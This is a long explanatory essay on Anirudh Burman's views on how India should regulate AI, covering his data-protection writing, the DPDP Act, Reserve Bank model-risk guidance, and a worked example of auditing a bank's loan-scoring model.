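# Anirudh Burman on how India should regulate artificial intelligence

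## Who Burman is and what he has written

Anirudh Burman is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher. Most of his work concerns public institutions, especially regulators, which are public bodies with legal power to make and enforce rules for an activity, as the Reserve Bank of India does for banks. He has written at length on how India should protect personal data and on how it manages land and cities. He has published one article on artificial intelligence (AI), in a newspaper in December 2023, where he argues that India's main difficulty will be whether its regulators can learn to oversee the technology.

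Policy Circle's *AI regulation* reports that India has not decided whether to give that oversight to a new central regulator, existing bodies or a mix of both. It identifies much the same obstacle as Burman does: few people in government have the skills to evaluate a model.

### Career

Burman studied law at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata and took a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2012, according to his Carnegie India profile, *Anirudh Burman*. Early in his career he worked at Amarchand Mangaldas, a commercial law firm in Mumbai, and at two Delhi research organisations, PRS Legislative Research and the Centre for Policy Research. He then worked on land records and on financial and regulatory reform at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute in New Delhi. While there he helped draft the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016.

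That law relies on a new profession, the insolvency professionals who manage a failing company while its creditors decide what to do with it. In October 2016, before the law he had just helped to write was fully in force, Burman and the economist Rajeswari Sengupta warned in a newspaper column that poor regulation of these professionals would lead to poor bankruptcy outcomes. Business Standard's page of his columns, *Anirudh Burman*, also lists another piece from that November, on the self-regulated insolvency professions of Britain and Canada.

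He then moved to Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he became an associate research director and fellow. He wrote nearly all his work on data and technology in those years. He was still hosting the centre's podcast in February 2024, but later left for WRI India, the Indian arm of the World Resources Institute. WRI India's *Anirudh Burman* describes him as its programme head for policy research and adds that he has served on government task forces on urban development and on data governance. He may have moved again. The 1991 Project's *Reform in Practice* (2026), an interview from July, gives his affiliation as XKDR Forum, a research group in Mumbai, though WRI India's page still lists him.

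The interview is about urban land, so it can't establish what AI policy Burman favors, but it gives a fair idea of his general outlook. He wants Indian cities to drop many of their limits on how high and how densely owners may build. He also says that denser building brings flooding and strains water, sanitation and waste disposal, and that the state has failed to supply the planning needed to deal with these problems. He therefore objects to many rules, but also wants the state to do more of certain things and to do them better.

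### His texts on data, regulators and AI

Nine texts matter for the question of how India should regulate AI, and eight of them are about something else.

- On regulators, April 2019: Burman and Zaveri (2019), in *How Responsive Are India’s Regulators?*, argue that India's transition to private markets depends on how well the state regulates them.
- On data law, May 2019: Burman (2019), in *Will a GDPR-Style Data Protection Law Work for India?*, considers whether India should copy the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.
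- On data law, March 2020: Burman (2020), in *Will India’s Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?*, calls for a narrow law aimed at injury from data processing.
- On data law, also March 2020: in an article for ThePrint, Burman doubts that a data authority with a mandate across all sectors could build the internal capacity it would need.
- On data law, July 2020: Burman (2020), in *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook*, objects to new bureaucracies created to deal with merely potential problems.
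- On data law, after the data protection bill of 2019: Burman and Sharma, in *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?*, examine the government's reasons for wanting personal data kept inside the country.
- On data law, November 2022: Burman (2022), in *Resisting the Leviathan*, welcomes a redrafted bill as a better balance between privacy and the economic use of data.
- On data law, October 2023: Burman (2023), in *Understanding India’s New Data Protection Law*, assesses the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's first law on personal data to cover all sectors.
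- On AI, December 2023: Burman (2023), in *The regulator’s challenge in the age of AI*, asks how Indian regulators can acquire the skills to oversee AI.

Burman has published little on AI. His one article, of fewer than a thousand words, appeared in the *Indian Express* in the week of an international AI summit in Delhi, with a note that the views were personal.

His other writing from the period adds little. Carnegie India's Political Economy team sent out forty-eight newsletter essays in 2023. *The Best of Ideas and Institutions, 2023* (Rai and Burman 2023) highlights about fifteen of them, on land pooling, Hyderabad's property prices, industrial policy, the health of Indian democracy and similar subjects. None is about AI, and the closest is an essay on digital finance, which reports that India has made real progress in opening bank accounts but that an unusually large share of them are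 inactive. The roundup left out about thirty essays, which could include one on AI.

Burman's talks follow the same pattern. He spoke at Carnegie India's 2020 workshop on the regulation of personal and non-personal data. In August 2023 he discussed the new data law on the centre's podcast, in Burman and Matthan (2023), *Exploring India’s Data Protection Law with Rahul Matthan*. The last of these on technology is Burman and Chander (2024), *Anupam Chander on the Challenge of Regulating Free Speech Online*, an episode about whether online platforms should keep their exemption from liability for what their users post. His known work since then is about cities and land.

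Readers may easily mistake a much longer paper, *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), for Burman's. Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu wrote it, and they state that the views in it are theirs alone. Carnegie India published it in November 2024 under its Technology and Society programme, which also carries most of Burman's data papers. The paper draws on seventeen interviews and several months of discussions with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars to describe what each group wants from AI rules. Carnegie India's *Closed-door Discussion on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2023) is an unsigned summary of a meeting held that June. It attributes its points to no one, and Burman's employment at the centre is not evidence that he made or agreed with any of them.

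### How India regulates

Government ministries write policy and draft most bills, and Parliament passes the statutes. A statute often leaves the detail to a regulator, which issues binding rules, inspects firms and penalises those that break the rules. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949, for example, lets the Reserve Bank of India issue directions that every bank must follow, so the Reserve Bank can change what banks do without going back to Parliament.

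Several of these regulators are fairly new. Burman and Zaveri write that since India began to open its economy in 1991, governments have set up independent regulators to signal that they would treat private markets technocratically and neutrally. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the lead ministry for AI, but Mohanty and Sahu expect the banking and telecoms regulators to play an important part too. The table shows what each body supervises, and its last column gives examples of AI systems that could fall within that body's field.

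| Body | What it supervises | An AI system in its field |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | Banks and other lenders | A model that scores loan applicants |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Stock markets, brokers, mutual funds | A model that picks shares for a fund |
| Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) | Insurers | A model that prices a health policy |
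| Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) | Telecoms operators | A filter that blocks spam calls |
| Data Protection Board of India | Compliance with the DPDP Act in every sector | Any system that processes personal data |

Unlike the others, the Data Protection Board enforces the DPDP Act across the economy, and the central government writes the detailed rules under it.

This division of labour works well enough when an activity stays inside one sector, but AI often crosses sectors. A bank may rent its scoring model from a software company that runs it on a third firm's servers, and the Reserve Bank's authority over the bank does not automatically extend to either supplier. In a speech to a conference of supervisors, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank made the general point that no single authority sees the whole chain of activity, so regulators can each act soundly within their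 own mandates and still leave a shared risk unaddressed (Murmu (2026), *Regulation in the Digital Era*). BasisPoint Insight's *Building a Unified Framework for AI Oversight* proposes a council that would cover the four sector regulators in the table and the competition and pensions regulators, and give them common standards for algorithms.

### Four kinds of rule, and one example

Debates about AI regulation use a few labels that seem to describe competing approaches but often do not. One example helps distinguish them.

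Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model learns to estimate the chance that an applicant will default from records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they repaid. The bank lends if the estimate is below 5 per cent. Suppose also that most past loans went to salaried men in large cities. If a woman who sells vegetables for cash applies, the model has little data on people like her, and it may give her a poor score even though she would have repaid. The bank is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it never lends to her and so never sees her repay.

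*Sector-specific rules* are rules for AI that each field's regulator makes for that field. The Reserve Bank, for example, would tell banks how to test and document their scoring models. An insurer that used the same software to price policies would follow IRDAI's rules, if there were any, and these might be stricter or looser. A factory that used the software to rank job applicants would have no such regulator.

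A *comprehensive AI law* is a single statute that covers AI in all sectors, including banking, insurance and manufacturing. The EU's AI Act is the standard example.

Much of the literature calls these two approaches "vertical" and "horizontal". The terms are useful but a little loose, since Carnegie India defines vertical regulation by the application it targets and doesn't say that a sector's own regulator must write it. In the same note, Carnegie India adds that regulating one application at a time is more work for officials but builds their knowledge of AI.

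*Risk-based regulation* imposes duties that grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. Law and Other Things, an Indian legal blog, describes it as making rules proportionate to the risk an AI system creates. The bank's loan model can prevent a household from getting credit, so it might need testing before launch, regular checks for bias and a person to hear appeals. Another of the bank's models, which chooses which customers to email about a new savings account, can do little damage and might need none of these safeguards. Mohanty and Sahu stress that regulators need some evidence of past harm before they can estimate the risk of future harm.

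*Use-based regulation* imposes duties that depend on what an AI system is used for, regardless of how it is built. If the regulated use is deciding who gets a loan, the duties are the same for a huge neural network and a simple formula with six inputs. They would not apply to a powerful large language model that only tells customers when their bank branch opens.

A system's use is often the best available clue to the harm it could do, but two systems with the same use can carry different risks. For example, two banks might both score personal loans by machine, one handling two hundred applications a year with a loan officer reviewing every refusal, and the other handling ten million and reviewing no refusals. A purely use-based rule would treat the banks alike, while a risk-based rule could impose far stricter requirements on the second.

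"Sector-specific" and "comprehensive" describe who makes the rule and how far it reaches, while "risk-based" describes how heavy the duties are once a rule applies. A country has to decide both, and it can combine either answer to the first with either answer to the second, as the possible rules for the bank show.

| | Same duties for every AI system | Duties grow with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-specific rules | The RBI makes banks disclose every AI system they use | The RBI demands testing of loan models but not of marketing models |
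| Comprehensive AI law | A statute makes all firms in India register every AI system | A statute demands testing of loan, hiring and medical models but not of spam filters |

The EU's AI Act belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* describes it as a "horizontal statute" with four tiers of risk. The Act places the scoring of individual borrowers in the high-risk tier. It is also largely use-based, since it sorts many systems by their purpose. A single AI law can therefore be risk-based, so preferring a risk-based approach is not in itself a reason for India to reject a single law.

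Burman's article uses none of these four labels. He writes about banking, telecoms and insurance and expects regulatory agencies to be at the forefront, which fits best with sector-specific rules. But he does not say whether India should pass a statute covering all sectors.

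## When Burman thinks a new rule is justified

Burman's fullest account of when he thinks the state should regulate a technology comes from his work on data law, in a March 2020 working paper on the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019. The bill would have governed how nearly every business in India collected and used personal data. It followed an August 2017 Supreme Court ruling, *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that privacy is a fundamental right under the Constitution. The bill was an example of preventive regulation, which imposes duties before any harm has occurred rather than penalties or compensation afterwards. Burman argues that it would have cost firms a great deal and given the state new powers while doing little for privacy.

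### The case against the 2019 bill

Burman's main complaint is that the bill regulated the handling of data without identifying which practices hurt people. Its definition of "harm" included "any discriminatory treatment", but lenders cannot avoid treating applicants differently. Burman accepts that public policy should deal with lenders who refuse people solely because of their gender or caste, but he objects to calling a decision harmful when the lender considers such a trait together with income, assets and credit history. This distinction is questionable because it would seem to permit a lender to mark every woman down slightly.

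The bill relied heavily on consent. Firms would have had to tell people what data they wanted and why, and get their agreement. The expert committee behind the first draft, chaired by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, had conceded that consent on the internet does not work, because people don't read the forms and couldn't negotiate them if they did. The committee still recommended stronger consent requirements. Burman finds no evidence in its report that these would help, and he cites studies that suggest they wouldn't. In one, users installing software spent a median of six seconds on the licence agreement. In another, which tracked more than 48,000 visitors to ninety online software companies, only about two shoppers in a thousand opened the agreement. These studies are about software licences in other countries, but it is hard to see why Indians would read privacy notices much more carefully.

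The bill also let firms use data only for the purposes they had stated. Burman cites an example from Norway's data protection authority, in which a bank's algorithm uses a person's Facebook activity to decide on a mortgage. He says this use of data might break that rule but might also lead a lender to offer credit to someone banks had overlooked.

Burman illustrates the cost of compliance with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the bill was largely modelled. Britain's Ministry of Justice had estimated that the GDPR would cost Britain a net £2.1 billion over fourteen years. Burman expects small firms to suffer most in India, where only about 4,000 of 63 million enterprises were large. The bill's exemption for small firms covered only those that processed data by hand. The British figure is a poor guide to Indian costs. In his 2019 article, Burman reported that the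 European Commission had expected the GDPR to bring a net benefit, and he admitted that the European estimates might not hold for India. Those estimates still support his narrower point that somebody should have done the calculation for India, which neither the committee nor the government had.

The bill would also have created a Data Protection Authority to write rules, supervise firms and punish violations in every sector. A banking regulator can come to know its one industry well, but this authority would have had to regulate hotels, car dealers and telecoms companies with little knowledge of any of them. Burman predicts that it would either issue many rules to look effective or punish firms harshly to look strong. The government could also have exempted any of its own agencies from the law and decided for itself what safeguards they would follow. He considers this a new source of surveillance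 power in a bill meant to protect privacy.

Burman still wanted a data law. In his alternative, firms would need consent to use personal data, and a regulator would ban particular unfair or deceptive contract terms. Firms would be liable for specific injuries, including fraud, financial theft, identity manipulation and discrimination on constitutionally protected grounds. He would keep some preventive duties, but only after an assessment of their costs and benefits, and they would be lighter for firms whose activities carry less risk. The regulator would have some independent members. It would publish each draft rule with its reasons and a cost-benefit analysis, and respond to public comments before finalizing the rule.

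### Concrete problems and potential ones

In July 2020 Burman applied similar reasoning to non-personal data, meaning data that isn't about individuals, such as average traffic speeds. A government committee had proposed that firms holding more than a certain amount of data should register with a new regulator and share some of it. Burman compared this to the "licence-permit raj", the system under which Indian firms needed official permission to open or expand many kinds of factory until the reforms of 1991. He predicted that firms would stay small to remain below the threshold, as manufacturers had done under similar rules.

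Burman wrote that regulation "must identify concrete problems". The committee had offered only hypothetical examples of how someone might trace anonymous data back to individuals, and such data would fall under the personal data bill anyway. It had also worried that the first firms to collect a lot of data would become too dominant to challenge, but hadn't explained why India's Competition Commission couldn't deal with them.

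A reasonable reply on competition comes from *Regulating data cloud and intelligence*, a paper from the Indian research group IT for Change, which argues that competition regulators either ignore the role of data or treat it superficially. Burman later seemed less sure himself. In Carnegie India's *Understanding Data Businesses* (2023), he left open what competition policy can do in a market where a few firms naturally tend to dominate. But in 2020 he argued that people who want a new regulator should first show that the existing one is inadequate, and that the committee had not done so.

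### The 2023 Act and its Board

The government withdrew the data protection bill in August 2022. Burman (2022) supported the decision in *The Withdrawal of the Proposed Data Protection Law Is a Pragmatic Move*. He wrote that the EU had decades of privacy law and court decisions before the GDPR, while India had almost none and would have put a "powerful but capacity-constrained regulator" in charge of an expansive law.

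Others thought the delay would be harmful. Future of Privacy Forum's *Are we there yet?* calls the outcome paradoxical because Indians had a constitutional right to privacy but no meaningful statutory protection. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, says in *Concerned about the withdrawal of the Data Protection Bill, 2021* that it wrote to the minister about the effect on people's digital rights, and points out that five years had passed since the Supreme Court's ruling. Burman favoured waiting because he thought a new regulator with no precedents would make more mistakes. That is plausible, but he did not estimate how much harm people would suffer in the meantime.

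A new draft in November 2022 replaced the proposed authority with a Data Protection Board, which would investigate violations and impose fines but write no rules. Burman welcomed the change because firms could try different ways of complying while the Board developed standards case by case. He added that India "may well require" a full regulator once its digital economy matures, so his objection to the authority was partly about timing.

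Parliament kept this design in the DPDP Act of August 2023. In *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, Burman notes that the Act also dropped the criminal offences in earlier drafts, the right to move one's data to another firm, and most restrictions on sending data abroad. He approves of the lower costs for business and calls the law "modest and pragmatic". He also welcomes the 2019 bill's "general preventive framework" but criticises its excessive scope, a milder position than his 2020 attack on preventive duties.

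His criticism of the Act is mostly about how much it leaves to the government's discretion:

- Section 17(2)(a) lets the government exempt any agency it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as security and public order.
- Section 17(5) lets it exempt any business from any provision. It must grant such exemptions within the Act's first five years, but they can last indefinitely.
- Section 9(4) lets it excuse firms from the rules on children's data, including parental consent, with no guidance on when it should.
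- Section 37 lets it block access to a firm's service if the Board has penalised the firm at least twice and recommends a block. Burman doubts that this has much to do with privacy.

He also criticises the Board. The government appoints its members and sets their terms of service. Only one member has to be a legal expert, although judging violations is the Board's main job, and the chairperson could leave that member out of a case. The chairperson also chooses who conducts each inquiry, which Burman thinks could compromise the Board's impartiality.

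More than three years after Parliament passed the Act, the Board had no members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Chaudhary (2026) notes in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were already referring litigants to the Board. Verma (2026) explains in *DPDP Dilemma* that a rule that took effect on 13 November lets firms apply to the Board to become consent managers, intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent.

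Most of the Act's duties do not bind firms yet. According to CADE's *India issues detailed rules for implementing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, the provisions on the Board took effect at once, but those on notice, security, data breaches and individual rights take effect after eighteen months. Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gives the date as 13 May 2027, nearly ten years after the Supreme Court's ruling. The government has continued to refine the requirements, including through an order on children's consent and data audits, which India Briefing covers in *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

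### Four premises

Burman's reasoning in these texts amounts to four conditions for a new rule, although he never lists them together:

1. Someone can name the harm, including who suffers it and how.
2. Existing law and markets fail to deal with it.
3. The rule's benefits exceed its costs, including the cost to small firms and the loss of useful services.
4. Some public body can enforce the rule competently and is itself subject to checks.

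Burman developed these ideas for data law. The rest of this section applies them to AI, which is an inference from that work and not a position he has taken.

### The loan model

In the earlier example of the bank's loan model, the vegetable seller loses a loan that she would have repaid, but it is less clear whether Burman would count this as a harm. His 2020 list of injuries includes discrimination on protected grounds, but the model may have no data on her sex. However, he treats poor access to credit as a serious problem for India. If his list doesn't cover her loss, it is probably too short.

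She is also unlikely to discover what happened. Burman quotes the information systems scholar Kenneth Laudon, who wrote in 1993 that databases had become so common that people could not know which ones held their details. Burman uses this point against consent, but it is equally a problem for a regulator that waits for complaints. The Data Protection Board can demand information from a firm only during an inquiry. If victims can't see a harm, someone has to look for it before they complain. For example, a rule could require the bank to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and check how many repay. That would be a preventive duty, but one limited to a specific harm.

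The constitutional objection is that violating someone's privacy wrongs them even if they lose nothing else. Burman replies in his 2019 article that the government should still weigh the particular mechanisms in a law that protects a fundamental right, as the EU did when it published an assessment of the GDPR's costs and benefits. This is a good answer on how to protect a right, but it doesn't establish what counts as a violation. He is uneasy with the *Puttaswamy* ruling, which he thinks made privacy an end in itself and drew attention away from the harm people suffer. Yet he would still forbid firms to process data without consent, partly on constitutional grounds. His own proposal would therefore bar the bank from secretly reading applicants' messages to score them, even if every applicant got a loan.

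On the second premise, existing remedies would probably not help the vegetable seller. The DPDP Act will give her a right to correct her data, but her data is accurate. Another bank could profit by lending to her, but it may have no better records of people like her. But the Reserve Bank could use its existing powers to make banks test their models, and Burman's reasoning supports trying that before Parliament passes a new law.

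Testing costs more per application for a small lender. If testing a model costs 5 million rupees a year, a bank with ten million applications would pay half a rupee for each, while a lender with two hundred would pay 25,000 rupees for each. The small lender might stop using a model, or stop lending to people with few records. Burman's preference for lighter duties where risk is lower would support requiring tests at the bank and perhaps none at the small lender.

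The Reserve Bank already supervises banks, so enforcement is easier here than it would be for an authority covering the whole economy. The Reserve Bank would still need staff who can judge whether a bank's test was any good.

### Rare but severe harms

The premises are harder to apply to a disaster that has never happened. Suppose India's power companies all use one AI system to balance the electricity grid, and each year it has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a blackout that costs 1 trillion rupees. The expected loss is 5 billion rupees a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save 2.5 billion a year on average, so it would be well worth buying for 1 billion a year. But a government that waited for evidence of actual harm would probably go without the safeguard for the first twenty years, because there is about a 90 per cent chance that no blackout would happen in that time.

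Penalties after a blackout would not be an adequate substitute. The largest fine under the DPDP Act, 2.5 billion rupees, would be a quarter of 1 per cent of the damage. Most firms would go bankrupt long before they had paid full compensation, so they would have too little reason to prevent the blackout. The enforcer would have to inspect the system in advance, while it still appeared to work perfectly.

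Burman's test may permit this safeguard, depending on what he means by a "concrete" problem. If a problem is concrete only once someone has suffered from it, the safeguard fails the test, and the test is wrong. If it is concrete once someone can explain how the harm would occur and give evidence that it might, the safeguard can pass. The second reading fits his work better. He wanted the 2019 bill to prevent threats to sovereignty and national integrity, among other injuries, and he was willing to keep preventive duties that were worth their cost. But none of his data papers discusses a harm so rare that past cases provide little evidence about it.

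His demand for evidence is still useful in such cases. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and in practice nobody may know the true number to within a factor of ten. An official who may assume any probability can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. A government could gather evidence from failed tests, near misses and accidents with similar systems abroad without waiting for the blackout.

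## Whether Indian regulators can oversee AI

Burman's reasoning on data law supports a new rule only if a public body can enforce it competently. His only article on AI, published on 19 December 2023, is about whether public bodies have that ability.

### The argument

Burman noted that banks and card companies already used AI to detect fraud and assess risk, online retailers used it to predict who would repay, and insurers used it to manage risk. He considered these uses limited but expected many more, because generative AI suited many tasks and was improving quickly. He also expected it to change how accountants, auditors and corporate lawyers work, and therefore the job of the professional bodies that regulate them.

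Burman concedes that customers' preferences may slow adoption, but he treats this as a further reason for regulation, since good rules can make people more willing to accept AI products. He adds that private incentives alone will be inadequate in critical parts of banking and insurance. He doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that a bank whose loan model wrongly refuses the vegetable seller loses only the small profit on one loan, so it has little reason to look for the mistake. He is more favourable to regulation here than in most of his work on data.

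In the previous months, the White House had issued an executive order on AI and the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act. Burman is concerned with the agencies that have to apply such rules. Since 2019, for example, SEBI has required mutual funds to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure only helps if someone at SEBI can evaluate it. He makes the same point about algorithmic auditing, which some regulators abroad had begun to explore. An audit examines a model through its life cycle to see how it works and whether its use causes harm, but regulators can only use an audit if they understand it.

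Regulators can hire outside help, and the Reserve Bank had reportedly contracted McKinsey and Accenture to provide analytics for its supervision. Burman argues that the regulator must still be able to evaluate what outsiders give it, and that relying on them for core functions "can become problematic over a period of time". He doesn't explain how. One likely problem is that a consultancy may also work for the banks and be reluctant to embarrass its clients. Another is that the people who have learned how banks' models fail will leave when the contract ends.

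Without central coordination, Burman expects enterprising regulators to find ways of coping while others fall behind. He therefore says the challenge is "to develop the capability to develop capabilities", meaning that the central government must learn how to build these skills across the state. The Indian state did something comparable over two decades, when it moved much of its work from paper to digital systems. But Burman says there is no significant body of knowledge on how it managed this, so officials have no method to copy.

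Most of this is plausible, but the case for central coordination is thin. If SEBI learned to audit trading models and the telecoms regulator learned much less, the difference might reflect where AI matters most. Uneven skill is a problem when a weak regulator faces a serious risk, and Burman gives no example of this. *Tailoring an RIA Framework for the Indian Context* (2025), a working paper on how India assesses the effects of its regulations, offers some general support. It lists limited capacity and weak coordination between levels of government among the long-standing obstacles to Indian policymaking.

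### An audit of the loan model

The bank in the earlier example lends only if its model puts an applicant's chance of default below 5 per cent. Under RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (June 2026), such a bank should keep an inventory of its models and sort them by risk. People independent of the developers should validate each model, and the bank should check for unfair treatment of particular groups of customers. Before approving a high-risk model, a committee of the bank's board should review its validation.

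Suppose the bank reports that its model predicted a default rate of 3 per cent among approved borrowers, and that 3 per cent did default. The report is accurate, but it leaves out the people the bank refused. A competent supervisor would ask for the results by type of income. Suppose the bank then finds that it refused 90 per cent of applicants with cash incomes, and that the model predicted an average default rate of 12 per cent for those it refused. This doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because people with cash incomes might default more often.

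To find out, the bank could use the random sample suggested earlier. If it lends to 2,000 of the cash earners it would normally refuse and 80 default, their default rate is 4 per cent. The model has overestimated their risk threefold, and as a group they would have met the bank's cut-off.

If the bank instead lends to only 50 of them and 2 default, the rate is again 4 per cent, and the bank can write much the same sentence in its report. But 50 loans are far too few. Even if the true default rate were 8 per cent, well above the cut-off, the bank would see two or fewer defaults in 50 loans about 23 per cent of the time. A supervisor who doesn't know this would accept either report. The official would then have recorded that the bank complied with the rule on bias, without either of them knowing whether the model was fair.

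The supervisor would also want to know why the model gives cash earners poor scores. Tools such as SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a particular score. SHAP might show that the vegetable seller's score is poor mainly because she has no regular salary deposits. Someone then has to judge whether missing deposits predict default or only show that the bank knows little about her. The draft tells banks to avoid spurious correlations, but recognising them takes skill.

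If the bank rents its model, the supplier may not want to explain how the model works. Under the draft, the bank's contract should give the bank enough documentation to validate the model and give the Reserve Bank a right to audit. This partly makes up for the Reserve Bank's lack of direct authority over software suppliers. But the draft lets the Reserve Bank have outside experts do the audit, which leaves room for the reliance on consultants that worries Burman.

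### How regulators consulted in 2014–16

Burman's article contains little evidence on how well Indian regulators perform. His earlier work with Bhargavi Zaveri, a researcher on financial regulation, contains more, but it is about public consultation, not technical skill. *Measuring Regulatory Responsiveness in India* (Burman and Zaveri, 2019) covers four regulators from January 2014 to April 2016: the Reserve Bank, SEBI, TRAI and AERA, which sets airport charges. Burman and Zaveri counted 1,357 instruments that were binding on whole classes of firms or people, and checked which were issued after a public consultation.

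They also drew up eighteen benchmarks of good practice and scored the regulators on the ten that concern the consultation itself. These include whether the regulator published the comments it received and whether it gave people enough time to respond. Each benchmark was worth up to one point.

| Regulator | Binding instruments | Preceded by consultation | Median days from end of consultation to final rule | Score out of 10 | Legal duty to consult |
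|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank | 1,064 | 14 (1%) | 658 | 0.02 | No |
| SEBI | 175 | 18 (10%) | 160 | 1.1 | No |
| TRAI | 48 | 27 (56%) | 58 | 4.6 | Yes |
| AERA | 70 | 29 (41%) | 218.5 | 2.4 | Yes |

The study lists the Reserve Bank's total as 0.2, but the bank's only score above zero was 0.0237, so the total should be about 0.02. In their newspaper article about the study, Burman and Zaveri credit TRAI with publishing its responses to comments, but the study gives all four regulators zero for this.

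Consultation matters for AI because it is a cheap way for a regulator to learn. Burman and Zaveri point out that firms often know things the regulator doesn't, and that a structured process lets them share that knowledge without raising suspicions of favouritism. A regulator that publishes a draft rule on loan models will hear from people who build them. If it also publishes their comments, everyone else can check them, which isn't possible with a consultant's private advice.

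Burman and Zaveri attribute TRAI's and AERA's higher scores to laws that require them to be transparent. No such law bound the Reserve Bank, SEBI or the insurance regulator, IRDAI. This explanation is plausible, but four regulators are too few to establish it, and the two with a legal duty are also the two that regulate infrastructure rather than finance. Some of the scoring is also harsh. A regulator scored zero for adequate time unless it allowed at least thirty days on every draft, so the Reserve Bank scored zero despite averaging 29.6 days. Many of its 1,016 circulars may also have been too minor to need a consultation.

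The most relevant gap in the study is the regulators' internal capacity. Burman and Zaveri could not score the eight benchmarks, out of eighteen, that concerned it because the regulators published no information on it. The study is therefore good evidence that these regulators consulted poorly a decade ago, but it doesn't show whether their staff had the skills to do their jobs.

### The Reserve Bank's work on AI

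The Reserve Bank has done a good deal since Burman wrote. In August 2024 it published a draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, on the models lenders use to select borrowers, score them and set prices. It then appointed a committee on AI in finance, which reported in August 2025. In June 2026 it published the draft described above, which was broader because lenders were now using models for many more kinds of decisions (RBI 2026). It issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026.

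It also consulted better than it had in 2014–16. The public had a month to comment on the June draft, according to DSCI (2026), an industry body for data security. The final text followed 132 days after comments closed, compared with a median of 658 days in the earlier study. But this is one case, and the whole process took more than two years from the first draft.

EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the final guidance makes lenders accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build. Lenders should validate bought models themselves even if the supplier already has, and their staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off. The Reserve Bank may add requirements for AI but has given no timetable. The June draft was fairly soft in form. It set out what lenders "should" do, and the Reserve Bank's directions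 prevailed wherever the two conflicted.

Lenders had a long way to go. The committee's report, RBI (2025), draws on two surveys of banks, other lenders and financial technology firms. Of the 127 institutions that reported using AI:

- 35 per cent tested for bias, but only while developing a model and not after they had begun to use it.
- 21 per cent monitored whether the data or the model's behaviour had drifted since launch.
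- 18 per cent kept audit logs.
- 15 per cent used tools such as SHAP.
- 14 per cent carried out regular audits.

At most of these institutions, a supervisor who wanted to know why a model had refused someone would have found no log to examine. These figures describe lenders, not the Reserve Bank, so they don't directly test Burman's claim about regulators, but they suggest that supervisors will first have to get lenders to produce evidence worth checking. The surveys also found that adoption was low and most models were simple, which gave the Reserve Bank some time to prepare. That time may be running out, as in August 2026 its governor urged banks to adopt AI responsibly and told a banking conference that many in the room were already using it (IANS 2026).

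The committee made 26 recommendations, some to encourage AI and others to control its risks. Several support Burman's view that regulators need new institutions and skills. The committee wanted a standing body of Reserve Bank staff and outside experts to advise on AI, and a separate institution to write standards and audit benchmarks for finance. It also suggested that the Reserve Bank consider setting aside 50 billion rupees, and another 10 billion a year for five years. The money would go mainly to shared data, computing power and innovation, which would help firms build AI but do little to help officials supervise it.

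The committee shows how much regulators rely on outsiders. Only one of its eight members was a Reserve Bank official. The others included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India, companies with an obvious interest in how the Reserve Bank treats banks and their suppliers. The Reserve Bank probably didn't have the same expertise on its own staff, but it needs people who can tell when outsiders' advice is self-serving.

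The committee recommended lighter compliance for AI that brings excluded people into the financial system, giving loans under 100,000 rupees as an example. The vegetable seller would probably apply for a loan of about that size, so the model used to assess her might be validated less thoroughly than one used for salaried borrowers. This could still be worthwhile if the cost of validation would otherwise stop banks from lending to people like her. The committee insisted on basic safeguards against discrimination, but with fewer formal requirements, more would depend on the supervisor's judgement.

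None of this applies to insurers, brokers or telecoms operators, which answer to other regulators. Burman's article credits SEBI with its disclosure rule and with starting to build AI tools for its supervisory work, but mentions no measure by IRDAI. If an insurer used the bank's software to price health policies, IRDAI would need someone who could ask the same questions about sample sizes and missing data.

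### Skill and incentives

Burman assumes that regulators would oversee AI well if they knew how. Jaitly and Shah (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Regulation in India*, a paper for an economics conference that August. Akshay Jaitly is a lawyer, and Ajay Shah is an economist at XKDR Forum, which Burman's July interview gave as his affiliation. They don't discuss AI, but they argue that officials in Indian regulators often know their industries well and still regulate badly, because the laws that created the regulators give them vague goals and great power with few checks. Officials then have little reason to weigh costs and benefits or explain their decisions, and outsiders who show them better methods change little.

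Jaitly and Shah would therefore rewrite those laws. Each regulator would have narrow goals and a board with a majority of independent members. Before making a rule, it would have to identify a market failure, compare several remedies and consult the public. The staff who investigate a firm would not also judge it. Much of this resembles Burman's 2020 proposal for a data regulator, and Jaitly and Shah cite his study with Zaveri on consultation.

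Their argument is strongest where officials already have the relevant knowledge. That reasonably describes what banking supervisors know about bank capital, but many of them may never have examined a machine-learning model. The official who accepts a sample of 50 loans may have good incentives and not know any better, so Burman's point about skill still holds. But an official who spots the problem also needs a reason to pursue it, particularly if the bank is large and the people it refuses will never find out.

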